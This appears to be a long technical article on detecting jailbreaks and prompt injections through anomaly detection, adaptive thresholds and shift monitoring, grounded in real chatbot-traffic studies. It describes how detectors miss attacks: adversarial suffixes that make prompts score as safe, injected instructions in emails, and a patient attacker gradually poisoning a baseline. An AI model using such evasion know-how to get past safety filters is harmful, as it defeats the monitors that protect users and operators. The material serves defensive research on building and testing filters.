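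The test is easier than it sounds. In three of the five strategies, the prompt claims that the model has special powers, so when one of these was left out, similar strategies stayed in the training data. People labelled fewer than 300 jailbreaks by strategy, and classifiers with an accuracy of a little over 80% labelled the rest, so some examples of the omitted strategy probably stayed in the training data too. Ethical appeals, the most distinct strategy and the one with the lowest TPR, had only ten hand-labelled examples.

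The jailbreaks also share vocabulary. Their most frequent keywords include "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "ethics" and "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak persona. The researchers suggest that talking explicitly about the model and its rules may be a sign of a jailbreak. A classifier that has learned this can recognise a strategy it hasn't seen before, as long as the new prompts refer to the model in the same way.

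Tests by Wang and colleagues and by Galinkin and Sablotny showed that supervised detectors do much worse when attacks differ in source or form from those in the training data. Shire and Kim also ran detectors that others had trained on other data. One from ProtectAI caught 85.8% of the injections in their ordinary test, while PromptGuard 2, which is meant for malicious prompts in general, caught 36.9%.

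The reply is therefore correct about attacks from unfamiliar sources, but it exaggerates how much a new strategy helps an attacker who still writes in a familiar style. A one-class detector would not necessarily do better on the attacks that a supervised one misses. If the shop's customers never send code, a one-class detector would flag an injection in code, but it would also flag a harmless script for a smart washing machine. It would flag little in a multi-turn attack, because each message looks normal.

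### Using anomalies to find benign examples

The security company Sophos stopped treating unusual inputs as suspicious and used them as training data. It experimented with command lines, the text instructions that people and programs give to an operating system, and its own account is the only source used here. Gelman and Bergeron, in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, explain that anomaly detection had produced too many false alarms to be practical for finding malicious commands. Ordinary classifiers also tended to flag harmless commands that were rare and complicated, because their benign training examples were mostly simple, frequent ones.

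The experiment ran through January 2025 on about 50 million distinct commands a day. Three anomaly detectors picked out unusual commands: an isolation forest, a rule based on distance to cluster centres, and a linear method that scores reconstruction error. After removing near-duplicates by cosine similarity, the team used OpenAI's language model o3-mini to label each remaining command as benign or malicious. Analysts checked a week of these labels and found that the benign ones were almost always correct. The team then added the benign anomalies to the training data of a supervised classifier.

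The method raised the AUROC of a classifier with Sophos's fuller training data from 0.614 to 0.894 on expert-labelled commands, many of them from real incidents. For a classifier that had learned from simple text rules, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.769. A version that used less computing power replaced the hand-designed features with embeddings and sampled 4 million commands a day. It raised the first classifier's AUROC to 0.806 and left the second's almost unchanged at 0.708. Because both the features and the number of commands differed, the comparison doesn't show whether embeddings caused the smaller gains. Gelman and Bergeron say that the method significantly reduces false positives, but their published results include only AUROCs.

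They also tested every version on commands from the three weeks after training, where the AUROC was about 0.998 or higher with or without the added examples. As with DeBERTa-v3, a test on data similar to the training set hid a large weakness.

The shop could do the equivalent by having a one-class detector pick out the legal paragraph, having a language model or an employee label it, and adding it to the benign training examples. Labelling is riskier with prompts than with commands, because people write jailbreaks to mislead language models. But these examples would come from the same customers whose prompts the filter will later screen, unlike the purpose-written examples that helped little with prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim leave open whether training data matched to the target prompts would remove the false alarms that remained in their tests.

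## The case for narrow baselines that are regularly renewed

A third position, between these two, is that a service can describe what its own users typed last month and rely on that description for a while, even though nobody can describe in advance everything that people might type into a text box. The appliance shop would model only its own customers' prompts and update the model as its products and customers change. This follows Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep each detector's task narrow.

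A narrow baseline (a reference set together with its threshold) helps because a prompt that is routine in one service can be alarming in another. A request for last month's payroll file is ordinary for an accounting assistant but very odd for the shop's chatbot. A detector fitted to both services has to accept it in both. A mixture model has the same problem because it only adds payroll as another cluster of normal prompts. However, a narrow baseline also makes more harmless prompts unusual. The legal paragraph might well pass a detector fitted to every kind of prompt, but it stands out against the shop's logs.

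### Baselines for applications, groups and users

| Baseline | Data needed | New users |
|---|---|---|
| All services | A large, varied collection of prompts | Covered at once |
| One application | Its logs, or a list of expected prompts before launch | Covered if they ask what others ask |
| One user group | Separate calibration prompts for each group | Covered once the service knows their group |
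| One user | That person's own earlier prompts | No baseline yet |
| One document | A trusted version of the document | Covered, but a new document has no baseline |

The amount of data builders need depends partly on how rare false alarms must be. By the ranking argument used earlier for 200 Dolly prompts, a new benign prompt outscores all $n$ calibration prompts with probability $1/(n+1)$. Builders therefore need at least 99 calibration prompts to hold the FPR to 1%, and at least 19 to hold it to 5%. For a stable threshold they need several times as many, plus separate prompts for the reference set.

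An application with few functions can start with a small set of benign examples. *AegisMCP* (2025) presents an intrusion detector for language models that operate tools on small local devices, such as those in a smart home. Its prompt filter uses a short corpus that includes 20 benign commands, such as rotating a camera or automating the porch light. The filter averages the embeddings of these texts and compares new prompts with the averages. Twenty commands may cover much of what a household asks of its devices, but as a calibration set they could not support an FPR below 1/21, or 4.8%.

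Even filters that learn from labelled attacks may need checking in each application. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its filter, trained on Russian and English, achieved an AUROC of 0.985 on one Russian test and 0.888 on an English one. It states that other deployments require evaluation in their own domain.

Separate baselines for groups are useful when the groups write differently, as the shop's English-speaking and Arabic-speaking customers do. The shop could keep its English reference set and calibrate a separate threshold for each language, which would require a few hundred prompts per language instead of a full set of logs. But a higher threshold for Arabic would also let more Arabic attacks through, unless the shop added Arabic prompts to the reference set.

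Baselines for single users revive Denning's 1987 idea of a statistical profile for each person. *Security Action Based on Anomaly Detection Using AI Model Profiles*, a Microsoft patent application by Shitrit, Oz and colleagues (2026), describes a system that builds profiles from embeddings of a user's earlier prompts and sessions, and of the sessions and responses of the model as a whole. The system compares each new prompt with these profiles and triggers a security action if the difference from any of them reaches a threshold. The application reports no measurements.

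The main claim lists four kinds of profile, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, as it does when long prompts are split into pieces. If the FPR is limited to 1% for each profile, the overall FPR could still be as high as 4%.

Such profiles suit an office assistant better than the shop, because an employee who writes 20 prompts a day supplies 99 calibration prompts within a week, while a customer who writes to the shop five times a year would need about 20 years. Profiles also rely on people keeping their habits.

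For new users, builders can start from the application's baseline and shift gradually towards the person's own. One standard formula for the centre of the profile is

$$\hat\mu_u = \frac{n\,\bar z_u + m\,\mu_{\text{app}}}{n+m},$$

where $\bar z_u$ is the average of the user's $n$ embeddings, $\mu_{\text{app}}$ is the average for the application, and $m$ sets how slowly the profile changes. With $m=50$, a user's own prompts have a weight of 9% after five prompts and 80% after 200. At first, the new user is therefore subject to the same false alarms as under a baseline for the whole application.

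### Comparing a document with a clean version of itself

The narrowest baseline is a single text. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare an email $x'$ that may contain an injection with a clean counterpart $x$ and measure the drift between their embeddings:

$$\text{Drift}(x,x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

This design avoids a basic weakness of one-class detectors, in which differences in subject and wording can hide harmful intent. Two versions of the same email share a subject and most of their wording, so any added instructions should account for more of the distance between them.

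Sekar and colleagues built the pairs from a public Microsoft dataset of emails that people wrote to hijack an email assistant. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote each email to remove the attack but keep the original task. They sampled about 86,000 of these pairs and generated another 86,000 in which both texts were clean. They then fine-tuned four encoders on labelled pairs, so "zero-shot" describes only how they use the encoders afterwards.

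On 51,603 test pairs, the method caught 81.8% to 94.8% of injections, depending on the encoder. The reported FPR was 1.7% with Sentence-BERT, 2.2% with Qwen2, 2.3% with Mistral and 5.5% with Llama 3. These rates are uncertain, because the accuracy and TPR in the same table imply FPRs of 0.3% to 4.1%.

Their method for setting the threshold would also be hard to use on live email. It aims for an FPR of at most 3% and for flagging about half of all pairs, which is the share of test pairs that contained an injection. If one email in a thousand were an attack and the detector flagged half of all emails, nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

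A larger problem is that Sekar and colleagues describe no source of clean counterparts for emails that have just arrived. In the experiment, the counterparts came from rewriting emails already known to be attacks. A language model could rewrite every incoming email, but it would change harmless emails too, and the FPR would depend on how much. Rewriting would also take time, and the model would have to read the injection. If it could remove injections reliably, the assistant could read the rewritten email and would not need the detector.

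The rewriting in the experiment was unreliable. In four of the five examples that Sekar and colleagues print, the supposedly clean version still contains the attacker's instruction to send an email. The encoders may therefore have learned to detect the deceptive formatting around the instruction more than the instruction itself.

Keeping a stored copy to compare against is more practical for documents that rarely change. Before the chatbot reads the returns policy, the shop could compare it with the version staff last approved, and replace the stored copy after every approved edit. This doesn't help with a letter from a new customer, which has no earlier version.

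### Ways to renew a baseline

The easiest way to renew a baseline is to keep the reference set and recompute the threshold from recent benign prompts. This can restore the planned FPR, but it doesn't change which prompts score as unusual. Suppose the shop starts selling to landlords, who soon send 10% of its prompts. They write formally, and in the two-dimensional example half of their prompts have a Mahalanobis distance above 3 and nearly all exceed the old threshold of 2.45. The FPR rises from 5% to about 14.5%. To bring it back to 5%, the threshold must rise to slightly above 3. Attacks that score between the two thresholds now get through, and the detector still blocks at least 40% of the landlords' prompts, which make up most of the false alarms.

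Adding the landlords' letters to the reference set addresses the cause. With nearest-neighbour scoring, new letters then have close neighbours and get low scores. The builders still have to recompute the threshold. If they use Mahalanobis distance or a Gaussian mixture, they also have to re-estimate the averages and covariances.

A sliding window automates the replacement by keeping only prompts from, say, the last 30 days. A window this short adapts quickly, but it also drops seasonal topics, so the first questions about air conditioners each summer look new. A one-year window still contains last summer's questions but adapts more slowly. The delay also depends on the scoring rule. A nearest-neighbour detector with a small $k$ needs only a few examples of a new topic to score it as normal, while an average shifts only in proportion to the topic's share of the window.

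Builders can also retrain a supervised detector. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a filter can adapt to new jailbreaks. They gave five defences one successful example of each of six attack strategies, and a language model generated up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy for training. The best defence, which retrained Llama Guard 2, on average cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. A logistic regression on embeddings was less effective against altered versions.

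The generated examples accounted for much of the gain. Averaged over both test sets, attacks succeeded against the best defence about 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with all of them. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) also uses synthetic attack prompts so that filters can adapt to new attacks that have few known examples.

Peng and colleagues also measured refusals of benign prompts from WildChat, an open collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences refused more of these prompts after adapting, but the increase was small for the best one. Benign training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. A new service would have to supply its own benign prompts.

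This kind of retraining renews what the filter treats as an attack, while the other methods renew what it treats as normal. It works only if someone notices a new attack soon after it succeeds and can release an update quickly. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the first attacks get through.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

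Builders can update the threshold after every prompt instead of choosing dates for recalibration. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule for this. Conformal methods set thresholds from the ranks of calibration scores and normally assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration set. The adaptive method drops this assumption and corrects the threshold based on its errors.

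Let $\alpha$ be the target FPR and $\alpha_t$ the working level at benign prompt $t$. The detector uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores as its threshold. After each benign prompt, the level changes to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prompt caused a false alarm and 0 if it passed, and $\gamma$ is the step size.

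With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, one false alarm lowers the level from 0.05 to $0.05 + 0.01(0.05-1) = 0.0405$. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 950th lowest to the 960th, so the next benign prompt is less likely to trigger an alarm. Every benign prompt that passes raises the level by 0.0005. Nineteen such increases offset the drop from one false alarm, so the level stays steady when one benign prompt in 20 triggers an alarm.

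With a larger step size, the threshold adapts faster but is less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in tests on the volatility of share prices, with a target error rate of 10%. They examined 12 shares and showed four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including one during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range expected by chance.

They also prove that the average error approaches the target for any sequence of data:

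$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof relies on the level $\alpha_t$ never moving far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so there are no more false alarms and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the detector flags everything and the level falls. Keeping the level near this range limits how far the total number of errors can stray from the target. With the shop's values and a starting level of 0.05, the average FPR over $T$ benign prompts is within $96/T$ of the target. That is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and about one after 10,000.

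*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A detector that flagged every benign prompt on one day in 20 and none on the others would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many attacks the detector catches. Six false alarms in a row would lower the level from 0.05 to −0.007, and the detector would then let every prompt through, including attacks, until about 14 benign prompts had passed.

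The rule also requires someone to find out which flagged prompts were benign. With share prices, the outcome is known the next day, but an alarm doesn't show whether the prompt was an attack. If the shop counted every alarm as false, six attacks in a row would switch the detector off, just as six false alarms would. If it instead treated every alarm as a real attack, the level would rise by 0.0005 with every prompt and reach 1 after 1,900 prompts, and the detector would then flag everything. Prompts that pass need much less checking, because $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 0 for every benign one and attacks among them are rare.

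### Detecting a change and adapting to it

A service can also monitor its traffic and renew the baseline when the traffic changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this with four supervised classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and a version of DeBERTa. The main monitor tracks the classifier's scores, so it applies to any filter that scores each prompt.

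The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \sup_x \big|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|,$$

where each $\hat F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 90% of the earlier scores but only 55% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, then $D$ is at least 0.35. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of these values.

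Each stream in the main test had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts with machine-made suffixes. The test had 800 cells, each a combination of classifier, type of change, window length and random seed. The monitor detected the change in 694 cells (86.8%), with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for the shorter window. It also raised an alarm in the other 106 cells, but either too early or on a matching stream without a change as well.

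A smaller test used real jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 cells (all ten with Llama Guard and seven of ten with DeBERTa), after 32.6 prompts on average. The onset was synthetic, since the jailbreaks began at a fixed point after 500 harmless prompts. A real service would probably see a few attacks among many ordinary prompts, which is harder to detect.

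Leong also tested a monitor that compares embeddings instead of scores, measuring how similar recent embeddings are to one another and to the reference embeddings. It detected the change in all 120 streams, using the first full window of changed prompts. Its false-alarm rate on unchanged windows was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier. The test started each window exactly where the change began, so its delays aren't comparable with those of the score monitor.

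Both monitors respond to any difference between prompts, including differences between kinds of harmless prompt. When Leong ran the score monitor for DeBERTa on a mixture of harmless questions, code, stories and longer conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new alarm limit on a representative sample reduced the rate to 2.6%. These rates are for alarms about a stream of prompts, not about single prompts.

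Adapting after an alarm was harder than detecting the change. Leong used a conformal method, which assigns each prompt a set of possible labels. Coverage is the share of prompts whose set includes the correct label, and it should be 90%. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to old calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. The ideal weight for a prompt $x$ is the density ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which the system estimates with a logistic regression trained to tell old embeddings from new ones.

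This failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts the regression could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every old prompt as equally unlike the new traffic, so all the weights hit their lower limit and carried no useful information about which prompts to favour. The system gave no warning that adaptation had failed.

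DeBERTa was the exception, but its results varied with the type of prompt. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased requests, but by only two percentage points on prompts with machine-made suffixes. Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights for two of the classifiers that had failed. On real jailbreaks, coverage then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

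This repair is promising, but the test doesn't show whether the filter became more useful. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, and a system that abstained on every prompt by listing both labels would have 100% coverage. Also, all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test doesn't show how the method would adapt to a change in what honest customers ask.

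### Objections and replies

One objection is that labels arrive too late for any of these methods to keep up. Suppose the shop uses the adaptive threshold and learns only 1,000 prompts later whether each alarm was false. If a sudden change then makes every benign prompt trigger an alarm, the shop blocks about 1,000 prompts before the threshold moves. The delayed labels keep lowering the level long after the detector has stopped flagging anything, until it reaches about −9.5. Recovery takes about 19,000 more prompts, and every attack gets through in the meantime. The FPR over the whole period is still close to 5%.

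The shop could stop the level from falling below a minimum, but then the guarantee would no longer hold. It could also reduce the delay by labelling fewer prompts. A service with 100,000 prompts a day could update its threshold using a daily random sample of 1,000. At an FPR of 5%, staff would check about 50 alarms a day, and after ten days the average FPR in the sample would be within about one percentage point of the target. Language models could do some of the checking, as they did for Sophos, although a jailbreak might mislead them too.

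Another objection is that a patient attacker can change the baseline. If every prompt that passes joins the reference set, the attacker can extend what counts as normal by sending a series of prompts that are each slightly stranger than the last. A sliding window makes this worse by discarding the older prompts that would have shown how far the baseline had moved. Baselines for single users are the most vulnerable, because an attacker supplies all the data for their own profile.

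Builders can limit this by adding only reviewed prompts or by capping how many each account may contribute. With $k=10$ and at most three prompts per account, an attacker would need at least four accounts to surround a new attack with enough neighbours. Builders can also keep an old baseline and investigate when the current one diverges from it. These precautions also slow legitimate changes. When a new fault affects hundreds of washing machines, the owners' questions have to wait for review before the detector treats them as normal.

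An attack can't become part of a fixed reference, but a monitor that uses one may miss a slow attack. In a simulation by Leong, changed prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the score monitor detected them 80% of the time. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time detected changed prompts at 4% of traffic, after more than 900 prompts. One of them, CUSUM, gave contradictory results on mixed harmless traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong does not claim it is robust. Even 4% is a large share for a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

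A shift alarm also doesn't show whether users or attackers have changed. The shop should add new customers' questions to the baseline but keep attacks out, so renewing the baseline automatically after every alarm would be dangerous. Leong recommends investigating alarms caused by harmless drift, without automatic enforcement.

Staff can often investigate by reading the prompts. If hundreds of long-standing customers start asking about the same error code, the product has probably changed, while strange prompts from a few new accounts deserve more suspicion. But many ordinary accounts could also send a jailbreak that has spread on social media, so staff would still have to read a sample.

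Some attacks trigger no alarm, so there is nothing to investigate. Leong streamed 22 prompts through the monitors, each with a machine-generated suffix that made it look safe to DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because successful attacks scored like harmless prompts. The monitor on Llama Guard, which the suffixes did not target, detected the change in 14 of 40. Comparing the two classifiers' scores on each prompt worked better. Large differences between the scores exposed 37 of the 49 prompts in a larger set that DeBERTa rated as safe after such an attack.

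## How much real prompt traffic changes

How often builders must renew a baseline depends on how fast benign traffic changes. Researchers have measured these changes in several large collections of chatbot conversations, and the results differ between individual people, whole populations and countries.

### Shares of known uses and new uses

Traffic changes when people use a service for the same things in different proportions, and also when they find new uses for it. Even a change of proportions can move the error rate. A detector's overall FPR is the average of its rates for each use, weighted by each use's share of the traffic:

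$$\mathrm{FPR} = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{FPR}_j.$$

Suppose a detector on a general assistant flags 1% of benign chat and 8% of benign code. If 90% of benign prompts are chat and 10% are code, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%$. If more programmers then start using the service and the split becomes even, the rate rises to 4.5%. The service now raises more than two and a half times as many false alarms per thousand benign prompts, even though the threshold and the kinds of prompts people write haven't changed.

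The increase is the 40-point shift in shares multiplied by the 7-point gap between the two rates, or 2.8 points. A change in proportions therefore doesn't affect the overall false-alarm rate if the detector's rate is the same for every use. If the rates differ, builders who have measured them for each use can predict the effect of a change.

They can't do this for a new use, because they have no rate for it. Suppose that, starting from the 90/10 mix, 5% of benign prompts become a kind absent from the reference set, and the detector flags 60% of them. The overall rate rises to $0.95 \times 1.7\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 4.6\%$, almost the same as in the first case. But now, as with the shop's landlords, one small group of users gets about two thirds of the false alarms.

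### Comparing prompts in embedding space

The most direct measurements come from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), which presents a framework called LENS. They used WildChat, an open collection of chats that users shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. After removing toxic conversations and duplicate prompts, they kept the first prompt of about 479,000 English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024.

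They then divided these prompts by time, user and place. They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 parts with the same number of prompts, which they call months, although the parts cover different numbers of days. They formed eight groups of users according to how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day. They also chose nine cities and regions with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Each comparison used 1,000 prompts from each side.

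Their main measure is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE embeds both samples and sorts the embeddings into clusters, so that each sample becomes a list of shares, $P$ and $Q$. It then blends the two lists in every proportion, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and calculates how far each original list is from the blend using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|R) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/R_i)$. This number is large when clusters that are common in $P$ are rare in $R$. The points

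$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The constant $c$ is usually 5. Identical lists give a score of 1, while lists with no cluster in common give about 0.004.

In the earlier examples, if chat and code each form one cluster, moving from a 90/10 mix to an even one gives a MAUVE of about 0.67, while adding a new use that takes 5% of the traffic gives about 0.97. Both changes raised the FPR to roughly 4.5%, although the first score indicates a large shift and the second almost none. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there are new uses, and the score can be high even when the detector blocks most prompts from a small new use.

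Seegmiller and Preum also report a Δ-score, which is closer to what a one-class detector does. The score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old set as a random old prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU, a third measure, reflects how many short word sequences the two samples share. All values below are averages over three language models.

| Sets compared | Comparisons | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU |
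|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later prompts | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Different user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Different places | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random samples of all prompts | 72 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The shift over time was much larger than random sampling would produce, and it grew with the time between the earlier and later prompts. The average of 0.54 combines short and long gaps, and individual comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.17.

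Judged by MAUVE, prompts from different places look almost unrelated, but the Δ-score suggests a much smaller difference. A Δ-score of 0.37 means that a prompt from elsewhere looks stranger than a local one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As a rough guide, suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve that shifts without changing width. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% would then flag about 7.6% of later prompts and 12% of prompts from another place. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so these figures only illustrate how a MAUVE score that suggests drastic change can accompany a moderate rise in false alarms.

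Prompts from two places can fall into different clusters yet lie at ordinary distances from the middle of the data, so the Δ-score is the better guide for rules that measure distance to an average. Nearest-neighbour scoring needs similar prompts in the reference set, so the difference that MAUVE measures is more relevant there.

### How far to trust the LENS figures

Seegmiller and Preum drew their random samples from all prompts, so the same person's prompts could land on both sides. Comparisons between places keep each person's prompts on one side, so a few very active people could make a region look distinctive. There are hints of this in the printed examples, where both prompts given as typical of Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports and both from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A fairer baseline would assign whole users at random to one side or the other.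 Without one, the score of 0.05 may reflect individual habits as well as geography. California and Tokyo, at 0.54, were much more alike than most pairs.

The comparisons over time measure each later month against all prompts up to some earlier month. A service that never discards old prompts would have a similar reference pool, but one that uses a sliding window might see a smaller or larger shift. The embeddings are averages of a language model's final-layer hidden states, so an ordinary encoder could give different distances.

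Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format. Frequent users often reused templates, while occasional users asked about a wider range of things. The researchers chose the pairs to bring out differences, matching very typical prompts from one set with very atypical ones from the other, so the pairs can't show how common each difference is.

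MAUVE was also a poor predictor of how changes in prompts affect model performance. Seegmiller and Preum compared language models fine-tuned on prompts from the same time period or user group as the test prompts with models fine-tuned on prompts from a different one. The matched models won 44% of comparisons across time periods, and lost or tied the rest. They won 87% across user groups, even though user groups are slightly more alike than months by MAUVE. A builder who wants to know how such changes affect false alarms therefore has to measure the false alarms directly.

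### Steady users and a changing population

A population can change because its members change or because new people join. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated these two causes using English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, from January to September 2024. To study people from when they started using the chatbot, they excluded everyone who had used it in the first three months. They then sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September to represent the population. A second sample contained all 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users, with about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 50 or more.

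A language model labelled the purpose and subject of every conversation. In the population sample, the purposes changed noticeably within six months.

| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

By the mixture formula, if a detector flagged 1% of benign lookups and website searches and 8% of everything else, such a change would raise its FPR from 3.3% to 4.4% over the period, even with no new uses. Average sentence length and the number of messages per conversation also rose, each by about half.

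Individuals changed far less than the population. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. The complexity of people's messages rose by 6% to 10%. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. People who became frequent Copilot users already wrote longer sentences and set harder tasks in their first conversations.

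Copilot's traffic changed mainly because new users differed from earlier ones, which explains most of the gap between how much individuals changed and how much the population did. Among people active on one to four days, those who joined later in the year differed from those who joined earlier in much the same way as the whole population had changed.

The shop's profile of one customer might therefore stay accurate for a long time while its baseline for all customers goes out of date. Many of the extra mistakes caused by an old baseline would involve new customers.

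Hicke and Tomlinson caution that averages can hide individuals who change in opposite directions. The labels are also broad. A customer who asks about a fridge in April and a heat pump in September is looking up a fact both times, but the two prompts may lie far apart in embedding space.

Phrasing seems to be habitual too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) separated the task in each WildChat request from the wording around it, for 7,955 users and about 140,000 conversations. Users settled on their wording within a handful of conversations, and expressions they used early on came back 5 to 50 times more often than others. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made them experiment again, so a service's traffic will probably change around the time it upgrades its model.

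### Evidence that individuals do change

Two studies of donated ChatGPT histories found larger changes within individuals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, covering December 2022 to February 2026. They classified each conversation as asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing feelings and reflections. Among 449 people with long histories, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of them. The share changed in parallel for people who had started at different times, so newcomers can't explain the increase.

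The size of the increase is uncertain because the classifier often labelled ordinary requests as expressive. In a check against human labels, only 35% of the conversations it labelled expressive were expressive, though it found 78% of all expressive conversations. At those rates, a labelled share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the labelled shares as upper bounds. They also found that people rarely expressed feelings without asking for something. Typically, someone would describe their symptoms and then ask what a new medicine does.

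Longer prompts of that kind could affect a detector even when the underlying question is familiar. If the shop's customers began to explain their family circumstances before asking about a repair, an encoder might place their prompts some distance from the old repair questions.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. It measured each person's range of topics with Shannon diversity, which increases as their conversations spread more evenly over more topics. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the measure used natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

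Among Copilot users, by contrast, the number of different purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10% to 30% over their histories. Differences between the two samples may explain the contrast. Hicke and Tomlinson followed new users for at most six months. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and their participants were active for about two years on average. In the Indian, Nigerian, Brazilian and Pakistani data, the typical gap between the months compared was 20 months. Habits could easily hold for six months but change over two years. People who have more conversations per month will also tend to cover more topics, which could explain part of the increase in diversity.

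The default model also changed during those years. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while the share about health was 33% higher and the share involving role play was 186% higher. People used the two models at different times, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o caused the change.

### What WildChat contains

WildChat supplies the data for much of the public research on prompt traffic, including LENS and tests of detection thresholds. Its users are unusual in that most appear briefly. Karnam and colleagues counted a single conversation for nearly 95% of users in the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and only 837 of its 2.6 million users met their requirements for a long history. These counts are approximate because WildChat identifies users by IP address. Several people can share an address, and a person's address can change.

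WildChat's mix of subjects is closer to that of Copilot's frequent users than to that of its occasional users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mixes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is smaller when two mixes are more alike, and found 0.19 for frequent users and 0.28 for occasional users. Among people active on no more than ten days, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% in Copilot, and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 3.5% in Copilot. The share of conversations spent gathering information fell over time in WildChat but rose in Copilot.

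A reference set of WildChat prompts would therefore contain a lot of code and fiction, but few of the quick questions that dominated Copilot. A shop that used this set before launch would be basing its model of normal prompts on people who differ from its own customers.

Software generated much of the larger release, WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson call conversations templated when at least 100 of them begin with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the release. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a chatbot character for a group chat in an online game. Others are prompts for extracting names from financial texts or translating recipes. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left later conversations out of their main analysis.

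Such prompts can suddenly change a detector's error rate. Prompts from one template look alike, so a detector is likely to flag nearly all of them or almost none. The most common template makes up 6.3% of the collection, so flagging it would add about six percentage points to the FPR over the whole period, and far more during a burst. The rate would fall again when the script stopped. Recalibrating during a burst would fit the threshold to that one script.

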